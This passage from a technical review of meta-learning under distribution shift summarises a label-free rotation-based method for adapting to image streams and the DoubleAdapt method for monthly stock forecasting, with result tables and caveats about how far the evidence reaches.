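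To control detection errors, the theorem requires c to be larger than 4M²/g². With M = 1 and 10,000 rounds, a gap of 0.5 requires about 150 examples per adaptation and a gap of 0.1 about 3,700, both far more than twenty. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the bound probably overstates the problem, since missing a switch between two nearly identical tasks should matter little.

### Adapting to a stream without labels

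LEEDS needs labels in every round, but *Learning to Adapt to Online Streams with Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that needs none at test time. Its network has a second output that predicts how far an image has been rotated (0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees). The method rotates the image itself, so the correct answer is available without a human label. A gradient step on this side task also adjusts the features that the main classifier uses.

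Meta-training simulates a stream of images whose distribution changes over time. The inner loop goes through 15 images, five from each of three distributions, and takes one step on the rotation task after each image. The outer loop then evaluates the network on labelled images from those three distributions and 20 others. At test time, the model repeats the inner loop on the incoming images.

The training data consisted of small photographs with 56 kinds of artificial change, such as blur or noise at a given strength. The test used five other combinations of change and strength, in a repeating cycle. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes, when the distribution changed after every ten images:

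| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no adaptation | 67.7% |
| Best competing method with adaptation | 68.9% |
| Meta-trained, adaptation switched off | 69.9% |
| Meta-trained, with adaptation | 71.4% |

When Wu and colleagues switched adaptation off, more than half of the gain over ordinary training remained, so that part came from a better starting network. Adaptation added the remaining 1.5 points. In another version, the inner loop processed the 15 images as one batch instead of in sequence, and accuracy fell to 67.8%. This suggests that processing the images in sequence matters, although the batch version also takes one gradient step instead of 15.

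Randomizing the order of the five distributions made almost no difference. The model had evidently learned to handle frequent changes without learning to predict any particular one.

They also tested the method on driving video, where the changes are real. On a held-out sequence of 101 frames, the overlap between predicted and true areas was 66.7%, compared with 63.5% for a network without adaptation. One short drive does not show how well the method would work in another season.

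Adaptation without labels can also only detect changes in the images themselves. The rotation task can reveal that images have become darker or noisier, but not that an early green field is now wheat instead of barley. The agency would still need its twenty labeled fields to learn that. It would also need a different side task, because a field seen from above has no right way up.

### Stock forecasts updated every month

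*DoubleAdapt* (Zhao, Kong and Shen, 2023) combines the next-period objective with a long chronological test. The model forecasts the next day's price change for Chinese shares and updates every 20 trading days, about once a month. Training uses data from 2008 to 2014, validation uses 2015 and 2016, and testing runs from January 2017 to July 2020.

DoubleAdapt learns an initialisation and also a way of transforming the data, so that last month looks more like next month. Each update has four steps:

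1. Transform the inputs and price changes of the past 20 days.
2. Take one gradient step on them from the learned initialisation.
3. Transform the inputs of the next 20 days, make the forecasts, and reverse the transformation of the price changes.
4. Once the true price changes are known, use the errors to improve both the initialisation and the transformation, with first-order updates.

For instance, a price rise after good news may be an overreaction that fades within weeks. If this has happened often enough, the transformation can learn to shrink such rises before the model trains on them.

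The main score is the correlation between predicted and actual price changes across shares, calculated daily and then averaged. The table also gives the yearly excess return in simulated trading. All four methods use the same recurrent network. C-MAML is a version of MAML that updates its initialisation only after it detects a shift.

| Method | Correlation, 300 largest shares | Excess return | Correlation, next 500 shares | Excess return |
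|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on all past data | 0.0629 | 9.3% | 0.0669 | 12.0% |
| Continued training on the latest month | 0.0633 | 11.7% | 0.0637 | 16.3% |
| C-MAML | 0.0638 | 11.2% | 0.0646 | 16.9% |
| DoubleAdapt | 0.0687 | 13.0% | 0.0686 | 17.5% |

DoubleAdapt had the highest correlation on both groups of shares, whichever of the four types of network Zhao and colleagues used. Among the 500 smaller companies, its lead over retraining was sometimes tiny, at 0.0653 against 0.0649 with one network. The results are averages of ten runs with no measure of spread, so a lead that small may be chance. DoubleAdapt was also much faster. With the network in the table and the 300 largest shares, all the updates in the test period took 61 seconds, after six minutes of initial training, while repeated retraining took 101 minutes.

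This is better evidence of performance on later data than the stock studies that used MAML for forecasting, because the test covers three and a half years, the model adapts throughout, and the baselines include both retraining and simple updating. However, it is not few-shot, since each update uses about 6,000 labelled examples (20 days of 300 shares). It also trains on seven years of data, which contain roughly 85 month-to-month steps, while the agency has four year-to-year steps.

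### Familiar changes and new ones

Zhao and colleagues also examined when the method helps. For each month of the test period, they compared the error of a simple model before and after it trained on the latest month. They call the quarter of months in which this update helped most "gradual shifts" and the quarter in which it helped least, or did most harm, "abrupt shifts". These are the correlations for the 300 largest shares:

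| Method | All months | Gradual shifts | Abrupt shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued training on the latest month | 0.0633 | 0.0643 | 0.0690 |
| With a learned initialisation | 0.0658 | 0.0703 | 0.0681 |
| With a learned initialisation and transformation (DoubleAdapt) | 0.0687 | 0.0755 | 0.0699 |

DoubleAdapt raised the correlation by 17% under gradual shifts and by 1% under abrupt ones. The learned initialisation alone, the part closest to MAML, raised it by 9% under gradual shifts and lowered it slightly under abrupt ones. Similarly, in the one-parameter example, rehearsal helps when the latest period is a good guide to the next.

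Each group contains only about eleven months, and the names are a little misleading. A month counts as "abrupt" if the previous month was a poor guide to it, even if the market had changed in similar ways before. Simple updating even had a higher correlation in abrupt months than in gradual ones. The start of the COVID-19 pandemic, which falls within the test period, is a better candidate for a new kind of change, but the study has no separate results for it.

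The image streams come closest to testing new kinds of change, because none of the five test distributions occurred in training. But each distribution is one type of change at one strength, so this does not by itself rule out training on milder versions of the test changes. All the changes were also artificial and altered a photograph's appearance without changing its class.

A direct test would hold out a kind of change rather than a period or a task. With the six-legged robot, researchers could meta-train on legs that weaken steadily and test on legs that fail suddenly or regain their strength. With crop data, they could leave every step from a normal spring to a warm one out of training, then compare the next-period objective, standard MAML and ordinary pre-training on those steps.
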